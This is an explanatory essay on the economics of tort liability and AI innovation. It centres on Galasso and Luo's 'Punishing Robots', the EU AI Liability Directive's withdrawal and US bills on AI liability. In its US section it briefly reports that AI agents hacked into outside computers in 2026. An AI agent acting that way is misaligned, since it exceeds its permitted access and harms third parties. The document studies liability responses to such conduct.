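# "Punishing Robots" by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo: its reception in AI liability scholarship and policy

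## What "Punishing Robots" argued and the evidence behind it

Tort liability is the legal duty to pay for harm done to others outside a contract. It compensates injured people and deters others from causing injuries. Product liability is the branch that holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Both can also affect research, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has reason to consider them when it decides what to develop. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo (2019) asked what this means for artificial intelligence and robotics. The twelve-page chapter is subtitled "Issues in the Economics of Tort Liability and Innovation in Artificial Intelligence".

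The economists Alberto Galasso of the University of Toronto and Hong Luo of Harvard Business School presented "Punishing Robots" at a conference in September 2017. The University of Chicago Press published it in May 2019 as a chapter in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda*, a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. The chapter discusses driverless cars, surgical robots and machines that assist the elderly, not general-purpose AI models, because it was written amid the policy debates of 2017. In February of that year the European Parliament had called for EU-wide rules on robots and on liability for what they do, and in September the US House of Representatives passed a bill on self-driving cars.

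Galasso and Luo were arguing against an older view that product liability slows innovation. Michael Porter, in *The Competitive Advantage of Nations* (1990), concluded that US "product liability is so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation" and recommended a systematic overhaul. Peter Huber had made a similar case in 1989, as did the legal scholars Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein in 2008. These critics worried about a chilling effect, in which fear of being sued could lead firms to hold back new technologies even when they were better than the products they would replace. There was little systematic evidence either way. When Huber and Robert Litan brought together experts on five industries in 1991, the experts came nowhere near a consensus.

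Galasso and Luo argue that liability affects which kinds of technology firms develop as well as how much they innovate, discouraging some technologies and encouraging others.

### The model

Galasso and Luo describe each technology i with two numbers between 0 and 1. The profit that a firm expects from putting the technology into its product is b_i, and the probability that the product injures someone is r_i. A further quantity, H, is the liability cost that the firm expects if an injury happens. It reflects both the chance of a lawsuit and the cost of fighting or losing one. H stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, since a suit also takes up employees' time and damages the firm's reputation. Expected profit after liability is then

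π_i = b_i − r_i H.

The firm already sells a product with an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. It chooses a research effort x, scaled so that x is also the probability of success, and pays x²/2 for it. Each further gain in the odds therefore costs more than the last. With probability x the firm ends up earning π_N; otherwise it carries on with π_O. It picks x to maximise

x π_N + (1 − x) π_O − x²/2.

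A small increase in x brings in π_N − π_O and costs x. The firm stops where the gain and the cost are equal, which gives the chapter's central formula for what Galasso and Luo call innovation intensity:

x* = π_N − π_O = (b_N − b_O) + (r_O − r_N) H.

The effect of H on research depends on the sign of the bracket in front of it, r_O − r_N. If the new technology is riskier than the old one, the bracket is negative and a higher H reduces research. If the new technology is safer, the bracket is positive and a higher H increases research, because the firm gives up less by replacing the old product when the injuries it causes are more expensive.

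An example makes the sizes easier to see. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the chapter.

| Technology | b | r | x* when H = 0.5 | x* when H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.40 | 0.10 | – | – |
| New, riskier | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| New, safer | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

For the riskier technology, research effort x* is 0.30 − 0.20H, so doubling H from 0.5 to 1 halves it. For the safer technology, x* is 0.05 + 0.08H, so the same change raises it by almost half. If one firm pursues each technology, the expected number of successes falls from 0.29 to 0.23, which looks like chilling, but the safer technology's share of them rises from under a third to more than half. Counting inventions alone would miss this shift toward the safer technology.

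Liability matters most for technologies that are barely worth developing. The firm invests only if b_N − b_O is greater than (r_N − r_O)H, where H is the liability cost. If the riskier technology's b falls from 0.70 to 0.55, the firm's investment x* is 0.05 at the lower liability cost, and the firm drops the project at the higher one. If b is 0.90, the same increase in H reduces x* from 0.40 to 0.30, and the project goes ahead.

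The formula does not determine how liability affects total innovation, which depends on what ideas are available and how dangerous the existing product is. *Tort Reform and Innovation*, a working paper by Galasso and Luo (2016), uses a fuller version of the model in which new ideas are drawn at random. It shows that a cut in liability reduces innovation overall if the old technology's risk is above one half. Below that point, the effect can go either way. The formula also does not measure welfare, because b counts the firm's profit and not the benefit to society. It assumes that the firm can pay H, which may not be true for very large harms.

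### The three studies behind the chapter

The chapter has no new data. Galasso and Luo rest their case on three empirical studies, two of them their own.

The earliest study is *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore. They compared expected product liability insurance costs with research and development (R&D) spending at large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. Higher liability costs went with more R&D when those costs were low or moderate, but with less R&D when they were very high. At the sample average, liability costs raised R&D intensity by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than for research on production processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

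Galasso and Luo take this as evidence that liability on average promotes investment in safety. Viscusi himself has been more sceptical. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), he wrote that causality is still hard to establish and that very high liability costs stop innovation. He added that even the new products that moderate liability encourages may not be worth what they cost consumers. He and Moore had also found that industries with rapid technological change bear high liability costs relative to sales, which he took as a sign that courts dislike novel technologies. That finding makes it harder to apply the 15 percent figure to a new field such as AI.

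Galasso and Luo's own first study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), examined the liability of doctors who use medical devices rather than that of the devices' makers. Many US states have capped the damages that courts can award for pain and suffering and other non-economic losses, which reduces what doctors stand to lose in malpractice suits. The study compared medical device patents by inventors in each state between 1985 and 2005, a period in which 25 states introduced, removed or reinstated caps. Patenting fell by 15 percent when a cap was in place, according to the chapter (the working paper's figure is roughly 14 percent), whereas it should have risen if liability discouraged innovation.

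Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that help them avoid mistakes, such as monitoring and diagnostic equipment, and that demand for these devices falls when the fear recedes. The details mostly fit this explanation. The fall in patenting was largest in specialties with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and close to zero in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change. The caps also did not affect the most valuable patents, judged by how often later patents cited them, so the lost inventions were probably not the important ones.

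The effect appeared mainly among inventors in the state that passed the cap, which is harder to explain because a device maker can sell across the country. Galasso and Luo attribute much of this to practising doctors, who often invent devices themselves and respond to the law where they work. In a study that Viscusi cites, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd found that deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell in states that adopted caps and similar reforms, so more safety patents do not necessarily come with fewer deaths.

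The remaining study examines a case where liability did discourage innovation. Vitek was a leading maker of jaw implants in the 1980s, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, had approved its products. The implants began to cause widespread problems late in the decade, and lawsuits bankrupted Vitek in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from these implants. It won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

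Galasso and Luo describe what followed in *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, a later article for the US think tank Brookings. Patients filed over 600 suits against DuPont in 44 states, while silicone suppliers faced suits over breast implants. In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reprint in an online appendix, DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. It stopped selling material for permanent implants of any kind but kept supplying material for other medical devices. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of polymer suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

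Suppliers had cut off implants but not other devices, which gave the two economists something close to an experiment. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices (about 35 percent in the Brookings article). US firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This makes it less likely that the decline happened simply because patients had lost confidence in implants. The suppliers' polymer patenting did not fall, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business. The *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published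 the study in 2022.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability as long as the material is not itself defective and they take no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Common law already protected such suppliers in principle, but the Act gave them a way to have a case dismissed early, under one federal rule. Implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this analysis as an illustration, not a precise estimate of the Act's effect, and the delay is long enough that the recovery could have had other causes.

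When suppliers can tell safe customers from unsafe ones at reasonable cost, Galasso and Luo prefer to hold them liable for what a bankrupt producer cannot pay. An exempt supplier has no reason to charge dangerous customers more or to turn them away. DuPont sold general-purpose materials to many industries and could not tell which customers were safe, so it withdrew from the whole market, cutting off careful firms too. The damage came less from the total amount of liability than from placing the risk on a supplier that earned little from bearing it.

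### Later work by Galasso and Luo

Two other studies by the same economists bear on the chapter's argument. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during computed tomography (CT) brain scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over two years. The errors were mainly in how hospitals had set up the machines. The FDA found no violation by the two manufacturers, and the courts cleared them.

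*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo 2019), later published in *Management Science*, found that patenting on radiation safety more than doubled relative to patenting on other features of the same kinds of device. Some of the new features were simple, such as dose displays and alerts. The main manufacturers also revived a shelved method of building up the image that was slower but could cut doses by up to 80 or 90 percent in some uses.

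No liability rule had changed, so the pressure came from public awareness of the risk. Hospitals cut back on high-radiation scans and replaced their scanners sooner. Safety research can therefore increase without any new legal threat to manufacturers if buyers know and care about a danger. But in the Brookings article, Galasso and Luo note that the FDA's advice also made medical staff more aware of their own legal exposure, which also raised demand for safer machines.

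The chapter models liability that firms anticipate. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied what happens after firms are sued. They followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020, measuring new products by applications to the FDA and lawsuits by multidistrict litigation, in which one federal court handles the early stages of many similar cases. In their summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, they count 37 such proceedings against 16 of the firms, with 215,483 individual cases.

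During litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, defendants were about 40 percent less likely to apply to introduce a new product in the affected category. The decline among other firms in that category was about half as large. Galasso and Luo found no decline in other categories, even for closely related devices, and the firms did not patent less. New product applications returned to their earlier rate from around the second year after the litigation ended. With the most detailed controls for trends in narrow fields of technology, the estimated decline is half as large and only weakly significant.

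The drop came quickly and lasted as long as the litigation did, whether that was short or long, which suggests that firms were waiting for it to end. Lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during a lawsuit because plaintiffs may use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. If this is why firms waited, faster proceedings would bring new products back sooner without reducing anyone's liability.

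Galasso and Luo also found signs of better safety. Devices that firms introduced during and after litigation had fewer reports of death and injury, and a larger share of the firms' patents dealt with safety during litigation. The comparison of death and injury reports is uncertain because the data do not show how often doctors used each device.

Federal regulation affected lawsuits over medical devices in two ways. For twenty years the FDA kept some 5.8 million reports of device problems in a database closed to the public, and only publicly available reports made lawsuits more likely. In 2008 the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that federal law preempts, or displaces, state liability claims over features the FDA reviewed in devices that passed its strictest review. Suits against those devices then became rarer relative to suits against high-risk devices that had gone through a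 lighter review, and the remaining suits were no longer associated with a fall in new products.

From this evidence, Galasso and Luo conclude that US product liability does not, in general, substantially reduce investment in innovation. The *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* published the paper in 2026. Their conclusion is stronger than any in the 2019 chapter, but most of the large-sample evidence for it comes from medical devices, where a regulator screens many products before sale.

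### Six questions about AI

None of these studies uses data on AI. In the last part of the chapter, Galasso and Luo name six areas for research. They say clearly how they expect AI liability to develop only in the first, and in the other five they describe trade-offs without predicting the outcome.

1. Producers and users: Galasso and Luo expect the burden of liability to shift towards producers as machines become more autonomous and users have less chance to prevent accidents. They would keep some liability on users while human supervision still matters, so that drivers and surgeons train and pay attention. How the shift will affect innovation is an open question.
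2. Federal regulation: should Congress set safety standards that preempt state law? Uniform rules would reduce uncertainty, which generally helps research, but an agency might fix the wrong standards early and find them hard to change.
3. The supply chain: how should the law divide liability among the makers of components and software, and when would an exemption like that of 1998 make sense?
4. Market structure and insurance: plaintiffs may prefer to sue large firms, but large firms can also bear the risk more easily. Insurance for a new technology may be expensive or unavailable, which could keep small firms out. Galasso and Luo do not predict which effect will be stronger.
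5. Litigation: will disputes over AI be easier or harder to settle? The complexity of the technology could make agreement harder, while machines that record their own data could make it easier, if courts can interpret the records and trust them.
6. Intellectual property: strong patents let a firm recover the cost of a safer design through a higher price, and easy copying weakens that incentive. When one firm builds on another's invention, how should they share the damages?

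## The chapter's citations and the European debate on AI liability

"Punishing Robots" ended with open questions, and few researchers have cited it since. IDEAS, an online index of economics papers, listed four works citing the chapter in June 2026, using data from the citation project CitEc. Its sister site EconPapers showed six citations in February 2026, probably because it counts some papers twice when they have more than one version. Neither figure is complete, since the IDEAS list omits at least one law article that cites the chapter.

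Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who edited the volume in which the chapter appeared, wrote one of the four works, *Economic Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They cite the chapter twice in a short section on liability, once to introduce the debate over tort law and robots and again for the point that the spread of AI depends on getting the balance of liability right. Their example is the driverless car, where sensor makers, telecommunications companies, carmakers and software developers may all hold back if nobody knows which of them would pay for a crash. They also warn that the risk of discrimination claims may lead a firm to avoid AI even where its staff are more biased than the algorithm, because courts can audit an algorithm more easily than a human decision-maker.

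Another of the four, *How does product liability risk affect innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2018), is an early version of the implant study, so this is a self-citation. *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) measures how exposed occupations, industries and counties are to AI, a subject not closely related to tort law.

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) come much closer to the chapter's subject in *Smart Products*. They model a monopolist that decides how much to invest in the safety of driverless cars, when to launch them and what to charge, using figures from the US car market. Strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, can make the cars safer in the long run, but it reduces early spending on safety and slows their adoption. Fault-based liability encourages early investment without making the cars less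 safe later. Galasso and Luo explain the danger of stringent liability in terms of market size, since a later launch means fewer sales and so less reason to invest in safety.

The law article missing from the IDEAS list is Kovač's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021), in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. Kovač argues that the people and companies behind an AI system may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award. A company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover has only those assets to lose, so it takes too little care. He therefore looks to safety rules that apply before harm occurs. Kovač cites the chapter as background in note 16, alongside classic works on the economics of tort law by Guido Calabresi, Richard Posner and Steven Shavell.

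Kovač is less careful in a later note in the same article. He warns that liability for data providers, operators or software engineers could hamper innovation, and cites Galasso and Luo's study of CT scanners in support. But that study found an increase in safety patenting, in a setting where no liability rule had changed. He also cites Viscusi and Moore, who found a negative effect on innovation only where liability costs were very high.

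Some other work on the same subject does not cite the chapter. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, study how liability affects research on robots and cite nothing by Galasso and Luo. Galasso and Luo themselves do not cite the chapter in their 2024 paper on lawsuits, although that paper mentions AI and European reform on its first page.

### Opposite uses of the later studies

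Writers on AI policy have instead cited Galasso and Luo's empirical studies, for opposite purposes. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) warns that even the prospect of regulation could delay AI. As evidence that such uncertainty discourages innovation, he writes that implant patenting fell by 35 percent after a "potential legal extension of product liability law".

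Gans was responding to calls to pause AI development until its harms were better understood. His objection is that some harms only appear once people use the technology, so a pause may teach regulators little. He sets this out in a model with two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b and, if AI turns out to be harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The regulator starts with a probability μ that AI is harmful. If it is, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, x₁, which runs from 0 to 1. When no harm appears, the regulator lowers the estimate to

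μ̃ = μ(1 − x₁) / [μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ].

If μ is 0.30, for example, an uneventful trial at half of full adoption lowers the estimate to about 0.18, and an uneventful period of full adoption lowers it to zero.

Suppose that the regulator can undo adoption if harm appears. Full adoption in the first period then has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is the weight given to the future. The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit of continuing if AI proves safe; if it proves harmful, the regulator stops and the second period is worth nothing. Full adoption is worthwhile when μ is below (1 + δ)b / (d + δb). (Gans's conference draft has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from his own expression for the payoff.) To take invented numbers, let b be 1, d be 4 and δ be 0.9. A regulator who ignored the value of learning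 would allow AI only if the chance of harm was below 25 percent. One who took it into account would accept a chance of up to about 39 percent.

The case for speed weakens if adoption is hard to reverse. A regulator inclined to allow AI should then usually start more slowly, although one inclined to refuse may still want a limited trial. The case for speed also weakens if researchers can find the harms in a laboratory before any public use, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume in the work Gans is answering. Gans thinks laboratory tests suit physical products better than systems that change how people behave. For example, a test might show that generative AI makes it harder to assess students but miss the new ways of learning that develop over time.

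The implant study gives this argument limited support. The surge in liability risk that Galasso and Luo studied came from lawsuits, not from a legislature or regulator extending the law. The 35 percent is also a shortfall relative to trend, as the Brookings article explains. Gans is right that uncertainty did damage here, but Congress chose a new statute as the remedy, so the episode is weak evidence against legislation as such.

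His model does not count against liability either. Tort law applies after harm has occurred, which is when Gans wants governments to respond, and it allows products to be sold before then. Gans cites the CT scanner study in a footnote as an example of an industry developing safer technology after concerns surfaced.

In *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity*, Luca Nannini (2025), a researcher in Spain, argues that the European Union was wrong to give up its AI Liability Directive. He cites Galasso and Luo's 2024 paper on medical device lawsuits, not their chapter, as evidence that litigation can lead firms to develop safer devices but also to introduce fewer products of some types.

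This is a fair summary of the paper, but the paper provides little evidence about the directive. It measures the effect of US lawsuits, whereas the directive would have changed the rules of proof in European courts. Galasso and Luo call for research beyond medical devices and the United States. Citing Gans, they also write that liability may favour safer products at the expense of technologies with novel risks.

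Nannini is less accurate about Viscusi and Moore. He writes that well-calibrated liability can raise R&D intensity by about 15 percent "at optimal levels", but the abstract of *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* gives the 15 percent "at the sample mean". Because the figure is for an average rather than an optimum, legislators cannot use it to determine how much liability to aim for.

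### From the 2017 resolution to the 2025 withdrawal

The European debate began before the chapter, which cites the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017. The resolution called for common rules and raised the possibility of giving the most advanced robots their own legal status as "electronic persons". Kovač was among those who argued against this, preferring to fit AI into existing legal categories.

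In February 2020 the European Commission published a report on the safety and liability of AI, connected devices and robotics. It concluded that existing law could deal with much of what was new about these technologies but had important gaps. Galasso and Luo's Brookings article responded to that report and is their fullest statement on policy.

They argue that liability matters most when buyers do not understand a risk. Many hazards of AI will only become clear with wider use, so they recommend central systems for reporting failures and accidents, like those for medical devices and air travel. They think liability is most likely to discourage innovation when damages are exceptionally high, safer designs are unavailable or too expensive, or court outcomes are very uncertain.

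The implant case led Galasso and Luo to worry about the supply of data and software for AI. Many providers will be large companies that serve many markets, as DuPont did, and fear of lawsuits could make them refuse to supply risky but valuable uses, such as medical ones. Galasso and Luo suggest policies to reduce uncertainty about liability but would keep any exemption narrow. They raise the same issue about online platforms and the companies that combine components into finished systems.

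The Commission's September 2022 proposals dealt mainly with a different problem, the difficulty of proving a claim. One proposal updated the EU's strict liability regime for defective products. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under ordinary fault-based rules.

A job applicant who suspects that a recruitment system rejected her because of her sex would have to show that someone was at fault, but the companies that built and used the system hold the evidence. Article 3 of the proposal would have let a court order them to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system once she had made a plausible case, with protection for trade secrets. If a company refused, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove, though the company could rebut that presumption.

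She would also have to show that the breach affected what the system did, which is hard with software that even its makers struggle to explain. Article 4 would have let the court presume this link under certain conditions. For providers of high-risk systems, the breach had to be one of five failures to meet the requirements of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety: poor data, lack of transparency, weak human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, and failure to correct known problems. The presumption would not apply if she could reasonably get the evidence and expertise herself. She would still have to prove that the rejection harmed her.

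The proposal therefore stopped well short of strict liability. Langlais and Li overlook this when they describe both 2022 proposals as moves towards it.

Nannini sets out several reasons why member states disliked the proposal. Disclosure of evidence caused the most discussion. Italy, Belgium, Austria and Lithuania said their own law had no comparable procedure. France led the opposition and by October 2024 was arguing that the directive might "do more harm than good", given countries' existing liability rules. Czechia pointed out that nobody had produced real court cases showing a need for it. Even governments that sympathised with its aims, such as those of the Netherlands and Sweden, found it too complicated.

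The Parliament was also divided. In January 2025 a draft opinion for its internal market committee recommended rejecting the proposal, while Axel Voss, the member responsible for it, published a timetable running into 2026. On 11 February the Commission announced it would withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". On the same day the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Nannini suggests the Commission was adjusting to American priorities, but his evidence is mostly the timing, and the objections in the Council were already months old.

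Voss accused the Commission of choosing a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies. In April he and Brando Benifei, a fellow member of the Parliament, wrote to the Commission that negotiators had dropped safeguards from the AI Act on the promise that the directive would cover them. The internal market committee voted in May to continue work on the rules after all. The Commission published the formal withdrawal on 6 October 2025.

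The product liability proposal had meanwhile become law as Directive 2024/2853, despite strong opposition from business. Galasso and Luo mention this opposition in their 2024 policy brief and reply that the slowdown they found during litigation was temporary and limited to the products in dispute. The brief does not discuss the AI Liability Directive.

| | AI Liability Directive | Revised Product Liability Directive |
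|---|---|---|
| Basis of claim | Fault | Defective product, without proof of fault |
| Harm covered | Any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination, invasion of privacy and financial loss | Death and injury, damage to private property, loss or corruption of personal data files |
| Help with proof | Disclosure for high-risk AI; presumed link between fault and the system's output | Disclosure; presumptions of defect or causation in some cases, including very complex ones |
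| Room for national law | Countries could be more generous to claimants | Countries may not depart from the common rules unless the directive allows it |
| Status | Withdrawn in October 2025 | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

A person injured by a faulty medical AI can therefore claim under the revised directive. The rejected job applicant usually cannot, and has to rely on national law and EU rules against discrimination. The directive has its own rules on disclosure and the burden of proof, so Nannini goes too far in describing it as harmonising the substance of liability but not its procedure. He is right that these rules do not help with claims outside the directive's scope.

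### Whether the withdrawal helps innovation

The Commission presented the withdrawal as a way to simplify regulation. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice president for technology, promised at the Paris summit to "cut red tape" and acknowledged complaints about overlapping rules. On this view, AI companies in Europe already face the AI Act and a stricter product liability regime, and another directive would add legal costs in a region that attracts far less AI investment than the United States. France and other governments also argued that such a complicated text would make the law less certain.

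Nannini replies that fewer EU rules can mean more complexity. For claims outside the revised directive, a company that sells across Europe has to deal with 27 national systems, each with its own approach to evidence and causation. Large American companies can afford the lawyers, but a European start-up may stay out of some countries. He adds that people will be slower to trust AI if they cannot get compensation, and that developers will invest too little in safety if others bear the cost of their mistakes.

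The argument about fragmentation is plausible, but the figures he gives for it are weak evidence. One is an 8.1 percent fall in company profits that a study attributed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. That law applies directly in every member state, so the finding is better evidence of the cost of common European rules than of the cost of lacking them. His figures for compliance costs, 2.5 percent of turnover for small firms and 1.8 percent for large ones, come from a study of taxation. The directive would also have left much of the variation in place, because it set only a minimum that each country could exceed.

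Economic models of the choice between strict and fault-based liability do not settle the matter either. Langlais and Li consider a monopolist whose robots can run autonomously or under human control. The maker is liable for accidents in autonomous mode and the user for the rest. More research widens the range of conditions in which the robot can run autonomously. Both rules lead makers and users to take the right amount of care, provided courts set the standard of care correctly. But a maker that meets the standard pays nothing under a fault-based rule, whereas under strict liability it pays for every accident in autonomous mode. Moving the maker to strict liability therefore reduces both sales and research in the model.

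This is not necessarily a loss to society, since the monopolist may have been doing too much research to begin with. Langlais and Li conclude that strict liability has no clear advantage in output or research. Their model and Dawid and Muehlheusser's results on driverless cars together give more reason to worry about strict liability than fault-based liability. The EU kept its strict liability measure and dropped the fault-based one. Andrea Bertolini, in a July 2025 study for the Parliament that Nannini cites, nevertheless judged strict liability the best solution for high-risk AI.

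The chapter's formula helps separate the two sides' claims. Easier proof would have raised H, the expected liability cost, and so favoured safer products over riskier ones. The withdrawal should do the reverse. Legal fees in 27 countries instead reduce b, the profit from a new product, whether or not it is safe. The Commission argues mainly that additional liability rules are a burden, and Nannini mainly that national differences are costly. Neither has measured how large these effects are for AI.

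Measuring them will be difficult because the directive never applied. The 27 national liability systems existed before the directive was proposed in 2022, and its withdrawal left them unchanged. Nannini proposes comparing start-ups, investment and patents in countries with different liability rules. To test the chapter's argument, such a study would also have to separate safety patents from other patents, as Galasso and Luo did for CT scanners.

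## US liability proposals and the question of who should pay

While the EU was giving up its AI Liability Directive, members of the US Congress were proposing liability rules. Most would make AI developers liable for more of the harm their products cause, though one would protect them from certain lawsuits. The proposals bear on three of the chapter's six questions: how to divide liability between producers and users, how to divide it along the supply chain, and whether federal rules should displace state law.

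The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) does not cite Galasso and Luo. Neither do the *Section-by-Section Summary* and *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan published on the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill. Similarities between the chapter and these proposals are therefore not evidence of influence.

AI liability became an urgent subject in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into outside computers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubted that existing law covered such agents. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected the policy to cause conflicts over who pays.

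### Developers and users

Galasso and Luo expect liability to shift towards producers, and give the example of a company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars. The company has the data to warn of an accident as it develops. It may also be able to spot users' dangerous habits so cheaply that redesigning the product makes more sense than relying on users to change.

Galasso and Luo still want users to carry some liability as long as machines need supervision. People find it hard to stay alert when they are not actively driving, and US investigators attributed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation, despite the manufacturer's warnings. Galasso and Luo suggest that regulators may need to require training or a special licence where the danger to others is high enough. They also expect liable users to demand safer, easier-to-use products,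 which gives producers a reason to develop them.

The AI LEAD Act would put most of the burden on developers. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, as well as federal and state attorneys general, sue a developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
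- It was careless about instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an explicit promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when people used it, or misused it, in a foreseeable way.

The last ground is strict liability, so a developer would have to pay even if it had taken all possible care. "Harm" includes physical injury, financial loss, damage to reputation and some emotional distress.

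Under the bill, someone who sues over careless design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This could be difficult when a model's behaviour comes from training, because the claimant would need evidence of how a differently trained model would have behaved. The bill eases this burden in two ways. A claimant need not show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The bill includes the alternative-design test as part of the carelessness claim, so courts would have to decide whether claimants could avoid the test by suing under strict liability instead.

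The bill's definition of design includes the choice of training data and any "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a developer could not easily argue that a dangerous ability was outside the design just because nobody intended it.

Under the bill, deployers would be liable as developers only if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system without checking it does neither. Her patient could still sue under state malpractice law, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill by itself therefore does little to preserve the careful supervision that Galasso and Luo want from users. A similar bill in the Illinois legislature, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, also limits deployers' liability to the same two cases.

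A Senate Judiciary Committee memo on the AI LEAD Act presents liability as a way to encourage safe systems without prescribing how companies should build them. This is close to the chapter's argument about the direction of innovation. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterwards. That provision would help past victims, but it does not fit the purpose of encouraging safe design because it could not change decisions that companies had already made.

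Hawley's second bill, with the Democratic senator Chris Murphy, is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which deals only with hacking by AI agents. The Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Operators of an agent would face criminal and civil liability for recklessness. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack.

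This division is closer to the chapter's than the AI LEAD Act's is, because users would be responsible for reckless deployment as well as deliberate misuse. When Hawley announced the bill, he wanted to hold AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill's standard for developers looks stricter than that, because "should have known" is usually a test of carelessness, which is easier to prove than recklessness and an unusually low bar for a crime.

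At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said criminal law had a role in dealing with AI agents. But he warned that hacking laws could fall short in some cases because they require proof of intent, a requirement legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. Roll Call reported that Ohm thought state tort law was already flexible enough to deal with many of these cases, but that he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

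A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties are people who never bought the product or agreed to its terms, such as the owner of a hacked computer. By the chapter's reasoning, liability matters most for these people because, unlike customers, they cannot bargain over risk or choose another supplier. Galasso and Luo expect contracts and insurance to help less when a new technology harms outsiders.

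Courts have begun to decide, without legislation from Congress, whether AI is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the developer of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. A federal court in Florida allowed her product liability claim to proceed. According to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court held that the app could be a product for claims about defects in its design rather than about the content it expressed.

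The distinction will be hard to apply to chatbots, whose design largely determines what they write. The ruling came before trial, so it did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death, and other courts need not follow it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider the question. The AI LEAD Act would resolve the question for claims under federal law by defining every AI system as a product.

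### Suppliers and customers who cannot pay

Many companies that use AI buy access to a large developer's model and put it into a product of their own. Some of these companies are too small to pay for a serious accident, which raises the question of whether the developer should cover the damages they cannot pay.

In a 2005 article that the chapter cites on the liability of users, the law professor Bruce Hay and the economist Kathryn Spier asked when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to others. If customers can pay in full, they alone should be liable. If they can't but are otherwise alike, the best rule is that they pay what they can and the manufacturer pays the rest. Customers still have a reason to be careful, because their own assets are at stake. The manufacturer has a reason to make the product safer, and it adds the expected shortfall to the price, which discourages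 purchases that are not worth the danger. The same logic applies to a supplier whose business customers may go bankrupt.

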